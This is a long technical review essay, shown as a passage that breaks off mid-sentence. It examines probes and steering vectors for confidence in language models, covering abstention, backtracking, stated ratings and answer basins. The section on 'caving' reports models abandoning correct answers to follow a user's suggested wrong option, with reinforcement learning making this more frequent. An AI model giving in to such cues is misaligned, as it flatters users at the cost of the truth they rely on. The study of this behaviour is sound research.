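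The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66. The decision probe reached 0.94 at layer 38, compared with about 0.82 for a prediction from all three confidence measures together. At the end of the question, before the model had read the options or its answer, the decision probe's AUROC was only 0.68. Results for Gemma 3 just after the answer were similar, at 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

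The activations therefore contain something that largely settles the decision before the abstention prompt appears. This is good evidence that the prompt doesn't create the preference from scratch. It is weaker evidence that the activations represent commitment instead of correctness, because the comparison between 0.94 and 0.66 has the same flaw as the decision–truth gap. The prompt determines Gemma 4's greedy response, so a good enough probe could in principle predict that response perfectly, but no probe could perfectly predict correctness if the model lacks the relevant facts.

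In Gemma 4, the weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01, as almost any two unrelated vectors would be. Gemma 4's decisions on SimpleQA also had very little to do with correctness, since it withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. The two directions would therefore hardly have aligned even if the model had based its decisions on a genuine but very poor estimate of correctness.

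When Kumaran projected the trials onto the decision direction, they formed two clusters. This fits a commitment better than an estimate of probability, which would more naturally vary by degrees. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. But a probe with thousands of inputs can separate the 2,000 trials it was trained on almost perfectly, so the clusters need checking on trials that weren't used to fit the direction. The AUROC of 0.94 doesn't have this weakness, because Kumaran calculated it on held-out trials.

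### Steering with the part that log-probabilities do not share

Kumaran built two vectors from Gemma 4's activations just after the answer to test whether the state behind the ratings affects abstention. The rating vector contrasted the 100 correct answers rated highest with the 100 rated lowest, and the log-probability vector did the same for log-probability confidence. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so steering with the full rating vector would also have moved the activations partly along the log-probability vector.

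Kumaran therefore removed the overlap. If r is the rating vector and u is a vector of length 1 along the log-probability vector, the part of r perpendicular to u is

r⊥ = r − (r · u)u

At these cosines, r⊥ is 88% to 94% as long as r. Kumaran rescaled r⊥ to 12% of the length of the residual stream, then added or subtracted it at the last token of the abstention prompt on 200 trials not used to compute the vectors.

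Subtracting r⊥ clearly raised abstention, and adding it lowered abstention by a smaller amount. Kumaran suggests that the rate was already too low to fall much further. This is plausible, since a change of 1.5 in the log-odds would move a 15% abstention rate up to 44% or down to 4%. But a vector that also disrupted the model could produce a similar asymmetry if the disruption increased abstention under either sign. Kumaran used no steering as the baseline, which does not rule this out. Reporting the log-odds of A against B would remove the floor effect, and steering with a random vector of the same length would help measure the disruption.

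This experiment improves on the steering of Gemma 3 in one respect, because its vector comes from a prompt in which A and B did not yet stand for committing and abstaining. The trials used to build the vector therefore cannot have introduced a preference between those letters. But the vector still acts at the token where the model chooses between them, so it could affect the choice without changing any evaluation of the answer.

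The perpendicular part of the log-probability vector also shifted abstention, so Gemma 4's decision is sensitive to at least two directions. Because r⊥ is one of them, the rating vector's effect doesn't come only from its overlap with the log-probability vector. But r⊥ may still carry information about the model's evidence, since the activations may vary along both directions together from question to question, and later layers may use either one as evidence. Kumaran could test this by measuring whether r⊥ changes the probabilities the model gives to the four answers.

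Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer that best predicted abstention. Removing the overlap would have left 60% of the rating vector's length, and Kumaran judged that the remainder would be hard to interpret. The causal evidence for a separate rating direction therefore comes from one model. The earlier steering experiments also used Gemma 3, and if its two kinds of confidence overlap this much, it is hard to know which one those experiments changed.

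### Separate directions for being right and sounding sure

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make a similar comparison without using log-probabilities as a stand-in. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. To measure how likely a model was to get a question right, they sampled 50 answers and counted the correct ones. This gives a graded target, whereas Kumaran's correctness probe had to predict whether a single answer was right or wrong.

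Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict the model's accuracy from activations under a prompt that only asked for an answer. They trained another to predict stated confidence under a prompt that asked the model to rate its chances of answering correctly without solving the problem. In Qwen, the probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models' activations contain good information about their accuracy, but that models fail to use it when they state their confidence.

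Miao and Ungar also found ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, because the two could share information in other directions even if one direction for each were perpendicular. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96–99% of its explained variance, and removing the ten stated-confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. Most of the information is therefore separate, although the accuracy probe lost more than a quarter of its explained variance at some layers.

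The angle also depends on how the researchers define the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead of probes, the cosine between the accuracy and stated confidence directions reached +0.26. With a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution together, it fell as low as −0.63. Because its sign can change with the prompt, the relationship is not a fixed property of the model. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instructions may have caused the change.

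For steering, Miao and Ungar kept the question the same and varied the notes they added to the rating prompt, from "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" to encouragement for the model to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activation for ratings below 25% from its average for ratings above 75%. The table shows the average rating, in per cent, at the two strongest settings.

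| Model | Dataset | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 24.0 | 54.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 38.7 | 51.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |

These shifts are large, but at these settings the vector was 75% as long as the average activation, compared with at most 15% in the experiments on Gemma's ratings. Vectors built only from MATH also shifted ratings on the other three datasets, and vectors from the base models shifted ratings in versions trained to follow instructions.

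Comparing activations within a question controls for difficulty and topic. Miao and Ungar write that it also controls for prompt framing, but it cannot, because they changed the framing to produce high and low ratings. Telling a model to be extremely uncertain gives it no new information about the problem. The vector is therefore a good candidate for a direction that controls how sure the model sounds. It also transfers between datasets, as one would expect of a general manner of responding.

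Their method for improving calibration supports this reading. For each question, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success, and the researchers choose the steering strength that should produce a matching rating. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The probe provides all the information about which questions are hard. The steering vector only moves the rating to the chosen value, and would do so equally well if that value were wrong.

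### Is readiness to commit still confidence?

In the notation of the abstention rule, readiness to commit is C − T, the model's confidence minus its threshold. If the threshold is the same for every question, C and C − T rank the questions identically, so correlations across questions can't show which of the two a rating reflects.

Readiness to commit can differ from the likelihood of being correct if the threshold for committing varies between questions. A model might often withhold answers about medicine or living people, however likely those answers are to be correct. If its ratings were also low on those questions, they would track its later decision to answer better than they tracked correctness. On this interpretation, stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to answer, and steering along its direction changes that readiness without changing the model's estimate of whether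 the answer is correct. Miao and Ungar's vector fits this description well. Kumaran's vector might too, but it contrasts ratings the model gave under one fixed prompt, so it could equally reflect the model's estimates of whether its answers were correct.

Kumaran still treats stated confidence as a form of confidence, describing the ratings as a "behaviour-facing confidence signal". A subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it is poorly calibrated. This resembles a second-order account of confidence, in which the model evaluates its own answer. That evaluation might rely on cues such as how familiar the subject is or how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues likewise describe Gemma's ratings as an evaluation of the fit between question and answer. If such cues are poor guides to correctness, the model will be confident for bad reasons and will act on that confidence.

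This defence is fair, and the calculation with z and n supports it, since a misjudgment shared by the rating and the decision would produce Kumaran's main results. But it needs evidence that the state is an estimate of correctness. In Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, ratings expressed in phrases had an AUROC of only 0.53 for correctness. A signal that close to chance doesn't count as an estimate of correctness just because the model uses it to decide what to withhold, since a tendency to commit would have the same effect.

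### Observations that would separate them

The most direct test is to change the stakes. An estimate of correctness should not depend on the cost of an error, whereas readiness to commit should fall as the cost rises. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a loss of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence C gains on average by answering when

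C − (1 − C)λ > 0, which means C > λ/(1 + λ)

The break-even confidence is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as expected if it estimates the chance of being correct. But the models' decisions hardly changed either. They kept answering almost everything, even when their own ratings implied that they should abstain. Since their readiness to commit apparently stayed constant, a rating that tracked it would have stayed constant too, so the result doesn't show whether stated confidence tracks correctness or readiness to commit.

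GPT-5-nano's results fit poorly with the view that ratings express readiness alone. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, its ratings averaged 51%. It acted as those ratings implied it should on only 19% of questions, mostly because it answered when it should have abstained. If the ratings had expressed only its readiness to answer, they would presumably have been higher.

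The same test would be more informative in a model whose decisions do respond to instructions. Kumaran and colleagues found four such models when they varied the confidence required for an answer. But they measured confidence under a prompt with no threshold, and they varied the cautionary wording only in the prompt after the rating. An experimenter could put the threshold or the penalty into the rating prompt as well. If abstention rose while the ratings stayed the same, the ratings would be behaving like estimates of correctness. If the ratings fell too, they would be tracking readiness to commit.

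A steering experiment could reverse the incentive, so that the model earns a point for submitting a wrong answer and loses one for submitting a right one. A model that applied this rule correctly would submit answers when its confidence was low. Adding a vector that raised its confidence should make it submit fewer answers, while adding one that made it readier to commit should make it submit more. The experimenter would first have to confirm that the unsteered model could follow the reversed rule.

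Asking about answers the model has not committed to would also help. Kumaran's rating prompt presents each answer as one the model gave earlier. An experimenter could instead attribute the same answer to another model, or ask for the probability that each of the four options is correct. Intervening on a direction that encodes confidence should still change those judgements and keep the four probabilities consistent with one another. Intervening on a direction that only makes the model keep its own answers should have much less effect.

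## Whether one confidence direction moves other behaviours

A model with an internal estimate of its confidence could use that estimate to rate an answer, decide whether to withhold or recheck it, or resist a user who suggests a different one. If a direction encodes the estimate, moving the activations along it should change every behaviour that depends on confidence, including those that weren't used to derive the direction. A direction that only made the fifth option, abstaining, less attractive could produce the fall in abstention that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, but it would not change the other behaviours.

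The strict form of the test also predicts the relative sizes of the effects. Suppose the log-odds of two behaviours change by s₁ and s₂ for each unit of confidence. A vector that raises confidence by d should then change them by s₁d and s₂d, so the ratio of the two effects should be s₁/s₂ whichever vector is used. Fetsch and colleagues came close to this test when they used monkeys' bets to predict the monkeys' direction choices. Experiments on language models have so far tested only whether the second behaviour changes, and which way.

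### From stated confidence to backtracking

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their reasoning, write "Wait", and start checking it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, using Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a 32B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1. In 84–89% of responses the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it proposed that answer about five to nine times.

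They built two kinds of vector. For the *confidence vector*, they followed each proposed answer with a sentence asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and averaged the digits weighted by their probabilities. They split the proposals at the median rating, sampled 100 from each half, and subtracted the low group's average activation from the high group's, at the last token of the inserted sentence. The *commitment vector* is the average activation at final proposals, after which the model stopped reasoning, minus the average at earlier ones. They measured these activations at the last token of the proposal, without asking about confidence.

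They measured backtracking as the probability that the word right after a proposal is one like "Wait" or "But". Without steering, such a word followed more than half of the earlier proposals and at most 2% of the final ones. The table shows how much each vector changed this probability and the rating.

| Model | Vector | Backtracking, subtracted | Backtracking, added | Rating, subtracted | Rating, added |
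|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +0.36 | −0.22 | −3.50 | +1.22 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.47 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +0.42 | −0.22 | −3.28 | +1.00 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +0.40 | −0.24 | −0.63 | +0.60 |
| Distilled Qwen | Confidence | +0.40 | −0.34 | −5.20 | +0.89 |
| Distilled Qwen | Commitment | +0.43 | −0.38 | −0.29 | +0.27 |

The confidence vector changed backtracking about as much as the commitment vector, which was made for that purpose, even though the two are nearly perpendicular (average cosine 0.03, and never above 0.12 near the best layer). The commitment vector, however, had little effect on confidence ratings. These results somewhat overstate both vectors' effects, because Cheng and colleagues made one vector of each kind from each of five datasets and reported the one of each kind that did best on the test set.

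### When the scale runs out

Adding the commitment vector raises ratings 31–59% as much as adding the confidence vector does (the "Rating, added" column), but subtracting it lowers them only 6–19% as much. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the top of the rating scale. An answer already rated 8 can gain at most one point, so the ceiling reduces the confidence vector's larger effect more than the commitment vector's, which makes the two look more similar.

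They therefore split the proposals by starting rating. The table compares the two vectors on all proposals and on the third with the lowest starting ratings, which had the most room to rise.

| Model | Confidence vector, all | Commitment vector, all | Confidence vector, lowest third | Commitment vector, lowest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +1.22 | +0.61 | +2.49 | +0.91 |
| Qwen 3 | +1.00 | +0.60 | +2.49 | +1.20 |
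| Distilled Qwen | +0.89 | +0.27 | +1.86 | +0.42 |

The ceiling hid more than half of the confidence vector's upward effect on these low-rated answers, but it doesn't account for everything. Even in the lowest third, the commitment vector has 22–48% of the confidence vector's effect, and in Qwen 3 it raises ratings by more than a point. I would call that weak transfer upwards and failed transfer downwards. This differs slightly from Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the commitment vector cannot steer ratings.

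Adding Olmo's confidence vector lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.37 at earlier proposals but by only 0.07 at final ones, where that probability was already close to zero. The average effect across both therefore depends on how many of each the experimenter includes.

Limited headroom cannot explain why upward steering had so little effect on Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, although Miao and Ungar suggest that the model responded less because it started out more confident than their other models. Its average rating on TruthfulQA rose by only about four points and stayed far below the top of the scale, while on MATH it started higher and rose much further.

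### What else could move both behaviours

The successful transfer could mean that the confidence vector just encodes how likely the model is to write "Wait" next. Cheng and colleagues built a vector for that likelihood from proposals with a high and a low probability of a backtracking word. It moved backtracking more than any other vector but hardly changed ratings. The total swing in ratings between subtracting and adding it was 0.4 to 1.1 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence vector.

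The vector might also encode how late a proposal appears in the response, because ratings tend to rise as the model works and so the high-rated proposals came later on average. To test this, the researchers built a new vector from high- and low-rated proposals at similar points in the response. This removed 83% of the difference in position, and the new vector kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The vector does not depend on digits either, because vectors from a prompt offering "low", "medium" and "high" also moved the 0–9 ratings.

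These are good controls, but I find it hard to dismiss the rival explanation that the vectors encode a general sense of good or bad. Cheng and colleagues decoded the vectors to find which words each would promote if the model turned it directly into output. Olmo's confidence vector gave "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other. The commitment vector gave words such as "However" and "But" at its negative end. A general sense that something is good would also raise a rating and make "But" a less natural next word. One could test this by building a vector from praise and criticism of things unrelated to the answer and checking whether it also moves both behaviours.

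The strength of the intervention also matters. The strongest setting worked best, and its added vector was as long as the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues report no results for a random vector of that length. When they steered every token after a proposal, they needed smaller strengths, because subtracting a vector half as long as the stream lowered Qwen 3's accuracy by about 41 percentage points.

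Gentler steering over many tokens also changed the length of the reasoning. When models continued from an earlier proposal, adding the confidence vector removed an average of 4.2 further proposals and about 1,300 tokens, while subtracting it added 4.8 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Overall accuracy barely changed. But among wrong proposals that the model was known to be able to recover from, adding the vector reduced the share that ended in a right answer from 16% to 11% in Olmo, 16% to 15% in Qwen 3 and 17% to 14% in the distilled model. It also made Olmo and the distilled model less likely to abandon a right answer. The samples are small (40 to 68 proposals per model in each comparison), but the pattern is what one would expect if the vector made a model keep whatever answer it had. Either more confidence without more knowledge or a greater readiness to commit would have that effect,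 and these results don't distinguish between them.

### Does the model use the direction when nobody is steering?

For each proposal, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the unsteered activations lay along the confidence vector, and correlated this with whether the model stopped at that proposal. The rank correlation was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen 3 (the highest possible value was 0.87). Stated ratings had weaker correlations with stopping, at 0.33 and 0.26. On responses that ended in a wrong answer, the ratings barely predicted stopping, while position along the vector still had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58.

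The correlation was zero in the distilled model, where the confidence vector had its largest effect on backtracking. Steering alone would have suggested that stopping depended on the direction more in this model than in the other two. The direction isn't irrelevant there, since the model's position along it correlated with the probability of a backtracking word, as in the other models. But Cheng and colleagues say that a steering effect does not guarantee that a model naturally uses the direction. They also note that models sometimes stop and commit to an answer they rate poorly, so stopping evidently depends on more than confidence.

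### Checking an answer

Saying whether an answer is correct should also depend on confidence. In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues restored whole activations or replaced them with averages. They didn't use steering, so they didn't test whether adding the vector for stated confidence changes how often Gemma rejects its own answers, which would have been a natural test.

They did repeat these interventions in Qwen 2.5 7B. Corrupting the answer lowered d′ from 1.44 to 0.83, and restoring the newline after the answer raised it to 1.25, recovering about 70% of the loss (74% in Gemma). Replacing the newline alone had no effect, as in Gemma, but replacing it together with the last answer token at layer 15 lowered d′ to 0.45, compared with 0.93 for the answer token alone. The newline therefore supports error detection in two models, as well as stated confidence. Sharing a position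 is a weaker finding than sharing a direction, because an activation of several thousand numbers could contain one pattern that drives the confidence rating and another that drives error detection.

Probes give some idea of how much the patterns overlap between tasks. Kumaran and colleagues trained one to predict Gemma's yes-or-no response on TriviaQA, and another on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The MNLI probe worked well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.93), but the TriviaQA probe did poorly on MNLI (0.59), where a probe trained on MNLI itself reached 0.87. The second comparison alone could have suggested that the two tasks have nothing in common. A direction fitted to one task reflects whatever helps prediction on that task, including features that don't carry over to others.

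Gemma was also shown wrong answers that it had not given, attributed to "the candidate". It detected these more easily than its own errors, and its average stated confidence fell from 0.31 for plausible wrong answers to 0.06 for absurd ones. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers still predicted which of the easier wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.84). This counts somewhat against the idea that the state after the answer is only an inclination to stand by what the model has said, but the evidence comes from reading activations, not changing them.

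### Giving in to a misleading cue

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies *caving*, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the same question comes with a cue towards it, such as "I think the answer is B". If models cave because they are unsure, making them more confident should make them cave less.

They measured confidence as the probability of the correct option minus that of the next best, on the question without a cue. This measure predicted caving moderately well (AUROC 0.69). To get a confidence direction, they took activations just before the model answered, again without cues, and subtracted the average for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones. They built the direction from one half of the data and tested it on the other, with no questions shared between the halves.

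Gupta and colleagues excluded steering that damaged the model, since that could change caving for reasons unrelated to confidence, and steering that barely changed confidence, since that can't test whether confidence matters. They kept only the steering strengths at which the model still got at least 85% of the uncued questions right. They then used a layer only if at least three strengths remained and confidence moved by at least 0.03 across them. This left 13 usable settings in four model families.

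In seven of the 13 settings, caving fell as confidence rose, and in the other six it rose. The clearest case of confidence changing with little change in caving is layer 29 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where steering moved confidence by up to 0.41 and caving by at most 0.03. Caving moved more in a few settings. At layer 23 of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, for example, raising confidence from 0.21 to 0.33 lowered caving from 0.70 to 0.55. At that rate, the 0.41 change at layer 29 would have moved caving by about 0.5.

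The measured effect could be slightly too small because the steering analysis included some questions whose cued and uncued prompts were identical. A processing fault caused this in 24% of the questions with a suggested answer. Even if every question had a suggested answer, correcting for the fault would raise the effect only from 0.03 to about 0.04. A floor effect is a more serious possibility, since a model that rarely caves has little room to improve. Caving in the tuned models ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

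### Random and label-shuffled vectors

For some settings, Gupta and colleagues also steered with a random vector and a *label-shuffled* vector, which comes from the same activations but with the "high confidence" and "low confidence" labels assigned at random. The shuffled vector is the stricter comparison because it lacks only the link with confidence.

They ran these controls at the middle of three depths, where four settings were usable. The confidence direction moved caving more than either control in three of the four. But it also moved confidence more, by 0.11 to 0.23, compared with 0.01 to 0.12 for the controls. Per unit of change in confidence, at least one control moved caving as much as the confidence direction did, or more, in three of the four settings by one calculation and in all four by another.

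If steering affected caving only through confidence, every vector, including the controls, should have the same effect per unit of confidence. A control that matches the confidence direction therefore doesn't count against the confidence direction. A control that exceeds it must be affecting caving by some other route, and if a meaningless vector can do that, so can the confidence direction. The ratios are also unreliable when a control moves confidence by as little as 0.01. The mixed signs across the 13 settings seem to me the stronger evidence, because a real protective effect of confidence should not reverse half the time.

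### Why higher confidence might not protect an answer

Steering could raise confidence in a legitimate sense without affecting caving. It adds the same vector on every question, while the correct letter varies, so the vector can hardly favour the correct option as such. It might instead amplify whatever preference the model already has. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for four options and an intervention that doubles every difference between their log-probabilities.

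| Condition | Correct option | Cued option | Each other option | Correct minus best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.20 |
| No cue, amplified | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.07 | +0.45 |
| Cue | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| Cue, amplified | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.05 | −0.12 |

Adding the vector raises measured confidence by 0.25, but the model gives in to the cue exactly as before. Gupta and colleagues add the vector at the position where the model answers, after it has already read the cue. A fairer test would raise confidence in an answer the model has already given and then challenge that answer. They studied such challenges by blocking attention to the user's objection, but not by using the confidence direction.

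Reasoning, by contrast, can add support for a particular answer. When the open model Tulu 3 8B worked through arithmetic problems before answering, caving fell from 0.84 to 0.10. On knowledge questions, where there is less to work out, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.64.

### Reading a failed transfer

Caving may hardly depend on confidence, and Gupta and colleagues have independent reasons to think so. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue reversed 69–92% of the switched answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. In most of the training pipelines they examined, the final stage of reinforcement learning made models more responsive to cues with no reliable fall in confidence. When the user began, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", Gemma 2 2B still chose the suggested option 71% of the time,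 compared with 14% without a cue. That is hard to explain as weighing evidence. If caving hardly depends on confidence, the two could still be correlated because a cue can change the answer with a smaller shift in probabilities when the options are already close.

Alternatively, models may have several confidence signals, and the experiment may have moved the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues built their direction from answer probabilities, while Cheng and colleagues used stated ratings. Miao and Ungar found almost perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence, and Kumaran could shift Gemma 4's abstention using only the part of either confidence vector that the other lacked. The obvious next experiment is to test whether steering with a stated-confidence vector changes caving, which nobody has tried.

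*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty further, into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general kind. For each kind, Braun and colleagues find the activation direction that would promote words for that doubt and the one that would promote words for the corresponding certainty, then take the difference. They use no confidence ratings or other behaviour to construct these directions, yet pushing along them can make a model hesitate and lose confidence on simple questions. This shows that more than one vector can make a model less confident. It is weaker evidence that models have four separate signals, because Braun and colleagues chose the four categories beforehand and a step in their method makes the directions perpendicular whatever the model is like. Hesitant wording is also to be expected when the directions are built to promote words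 of doubt.

A single failed transfer can't establish that each behaviour has its own confidence signal, with none shared. That would take vectors built from several behaviours that clearly depend on confidence, each tested on all the others and failing in nearly every case. Cheng and colleagues made the only such comparison between two behaviours, and one of its two transfers worked. The failed transfer is roughly what we would expect from a shared signal if confidence feeds into the decision to stop, because steering that decision need not change the confidence that precedes it.

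## Steering vectors that change answers without carrying the concept

A vector built to favour correct answers can favour wrong ones instead. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, made such a vector for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and tested it on questions about social stereotypes (BBQ) and safe behaviour (SafetyBench). The vector favoured whichever answer the model already assigned a higher probability.

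To build the steering vector, they appended answer options to each question and subtracted the activation at the end of a wrong option from the activation at the end of the correct one. They averaged these differences over *aligned* questions, where the model gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong one. They then added at most a tenth of this average to the model's activations while it scored the options. The test included 100 aligned questions and 100 *conflict* questions from BBQ, and 300 of each from SafetyBench. In conflict questions, the wrong answer had more probability before steering.

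The correct answer gained more log-probability than the wrong one on aligned questions, but the wrong answer gained more on conflict questions. The model already preferred the wrong answer there, and steering strengthened that preference rather than turning right answers into wrong ones. Yu and colleagues plot these changes with 95% intervals but give no figures for their size, and they tested steering in only one model.

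Yu and colleagues base their explanation on the *answer basin*, the set of all continuations that give the same answer. The basin's mass is the total probability of those continuations. They propose that directions labelled "correctness" or "safety" actually follow this mass. In four models, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which was more probable. These probes then picked the right answer to 70–83% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50–65% for choosing the option with the highest average log-probability per token.

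They also trained probes with ordinary labels for right and wrong answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the probes beat that baseline when the right answers in the training pairs were more probable than the wrong ones, and fell below it when they were less probable. The effect was smaller when another model reasoned through arithmetic problems, where the probes scored 78.7% with the first kind of pair and 70.7% with the second. A probe that had learned only to prefer improbable answers should have scored much lower than 70.7%, although questions on which nearly all the sampled solutions agreed would raise both scores.

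The steering result counts against the idea that the vector tracks actual correctness, but less clearly against the idea that it encodes the model's belief about correctness. If a wrong answer is more probable, the model may believe that answer is right, and a vector that encoded this belief would reverse in the same way.

### The same mechanism in a confidence vector

If confidence means the probability a model assigns to its top answer, a vector that favours that answer raises confidence by definition, whether the answer is right or wrong. This mechanism therefore partly fits the label "confidence vector".

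Yu and colleagues also found a signal at the last token of the prompt, where Kumaran and colleagues read the vector that changed Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate. Probes there could predict how concentrated the model's answers would be, as measured by

C₂ = Σ m(a)²

where m(a) is the probability of answer a. The probes put two questions in the right order 63–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups of trials behind the abstention vector differ in concentration as well. Their average probabilities correspond to a C₂ of about 0.44 for the high-confidence group and 0.22 for the low-confidence group, if the three remaining answers share what is left equally.

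If the abstention vector only sharpens the distribution over the five options, it can raise or lower the probability of abstaining, depending on the starting probabilities. In an invented example, the best answer starts at 0.50, abstaining at 0.20 and each other answer at 0.10. Doubling every difference in log-probability raises the best answer to 0.78 and lowers abstaining to 0.13. If abstaining starts at 0.50 and the best answer at 0.20, the same change raises abstaining to 0.78.

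Sharpening or flattening the option probabilities never changes which option is most probable. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so a vector that only sharpened or flattened would have left its abstention rate at 28.2%, but the rate fell to 7.0% under the strongest addition. The vector must therefore have made an answer more probable than abstaining on at least three quarters of the questions where abstaining had been most probable. Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so their mechanism can't fully explain Gemma's abstentions.

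The vector may still sharpen the preferences among the four real answers and separately make option 5, abstaining, less likely to be chosen. Comparing the changes on questions where an answer was most probable with those where abstaining was most probable would help separate the two effects. Sharper probabilities alone would be weak evidence of a change in an internal estimate, since lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens them without changing how the model evaluates any answer.

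### Changing an answer and changing a state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) distinguish three claims about an intervention and give a test for each. The last column of the table applies them to confidence.

| Claim | Test | Counterpart for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The edit directly changes the output | Apply it at the very end of the network | The vector changes the response when added just before the output |
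| The edit controls later computation | Apply it before later layers and look for a change in behaviour | The vector changes the response when added in the middle layers |
| The edit changes a state that the model computes from | Write in a new value, vary the next operation and check each result | The vector raises confidence, and the response changes as each new rule for using confidence requires |

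The abstention experiment meets the second test. Rewarding a model for submitting wrong answers would be one way to run the third test, because higher confidence should then make the model submit fewer answers.

Shih and colleagues show that an intervention can pass the third test. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at this bit's token to carry the opposite value but left the written token unchanged.

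If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value. It did so on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for control edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the resulting state changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

They then tried ordinary steering under the first set of rules, and it produced the desired next state on 64% of new examples, not far below 80%. But only 6–13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the small set of dimensions that held the state. Later layers may have converted the rest into a change of state, but the similar success rates are no evidence that they did.

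### Steering at natural magnitude

Shih and colleagues also asked whether steering puts a model into a state it reaches without steering. They used Qwen 2.5 7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The steering vector came from the average output of a few attention heads on prompts whose examples had the correct answers.

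The reference intervention replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the effect of each single-layer intervention as a fraction of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
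| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Another task's vector, same length as the full-strength vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length as the full-strength vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the length of the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength vector was 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering worked only when it pushed the activations much further than the correct prompt did. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well.

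Shih and colleagues chose these two cases, one task and layer per model, because steering worked well there. They also intervened only at the last token, while the earlier tokens still carried the shuffled examples. The natural activation may have failed because the model represents the task at other positions or builds it up over several layers.

Gemma's stated confidence does better on this test. When Kumaran and colleagues restored the natural activation at one position and one layer, they recovered 24% of the lost confidence in the rating. They didn't run the same comparison for abstention. In both experiments, they set the vector's length relative to the residual stream, so the reported strengths don't show how large the added vector is compared with the natural gap between confident and unconfident trials. Their check against ordinary variation is looser, because two questions can differ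 in many ways besides confidence.

The concern is greater for Cheng and colleagues, whose strongest vectors were as long as the residual stream vector. Using a small vector doesn't rule it out, though, since Yu and colleagues found their reversal with a vector at most a tenth the size of the average natural difference.

### The direct route to the output tokens

A vector can also change an answer by pointing towards the token that expresses it. After the last layer, a model scores each possible next token t roughly as

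score(t) = (u_t · h)/s

where h is the residual stream, u_t is a fixed output vector for that token and s rescales the stream to a standard size. If a steering vector v passes through the remaining layers unchanged, the log-odds of option 5 against option 2 change by

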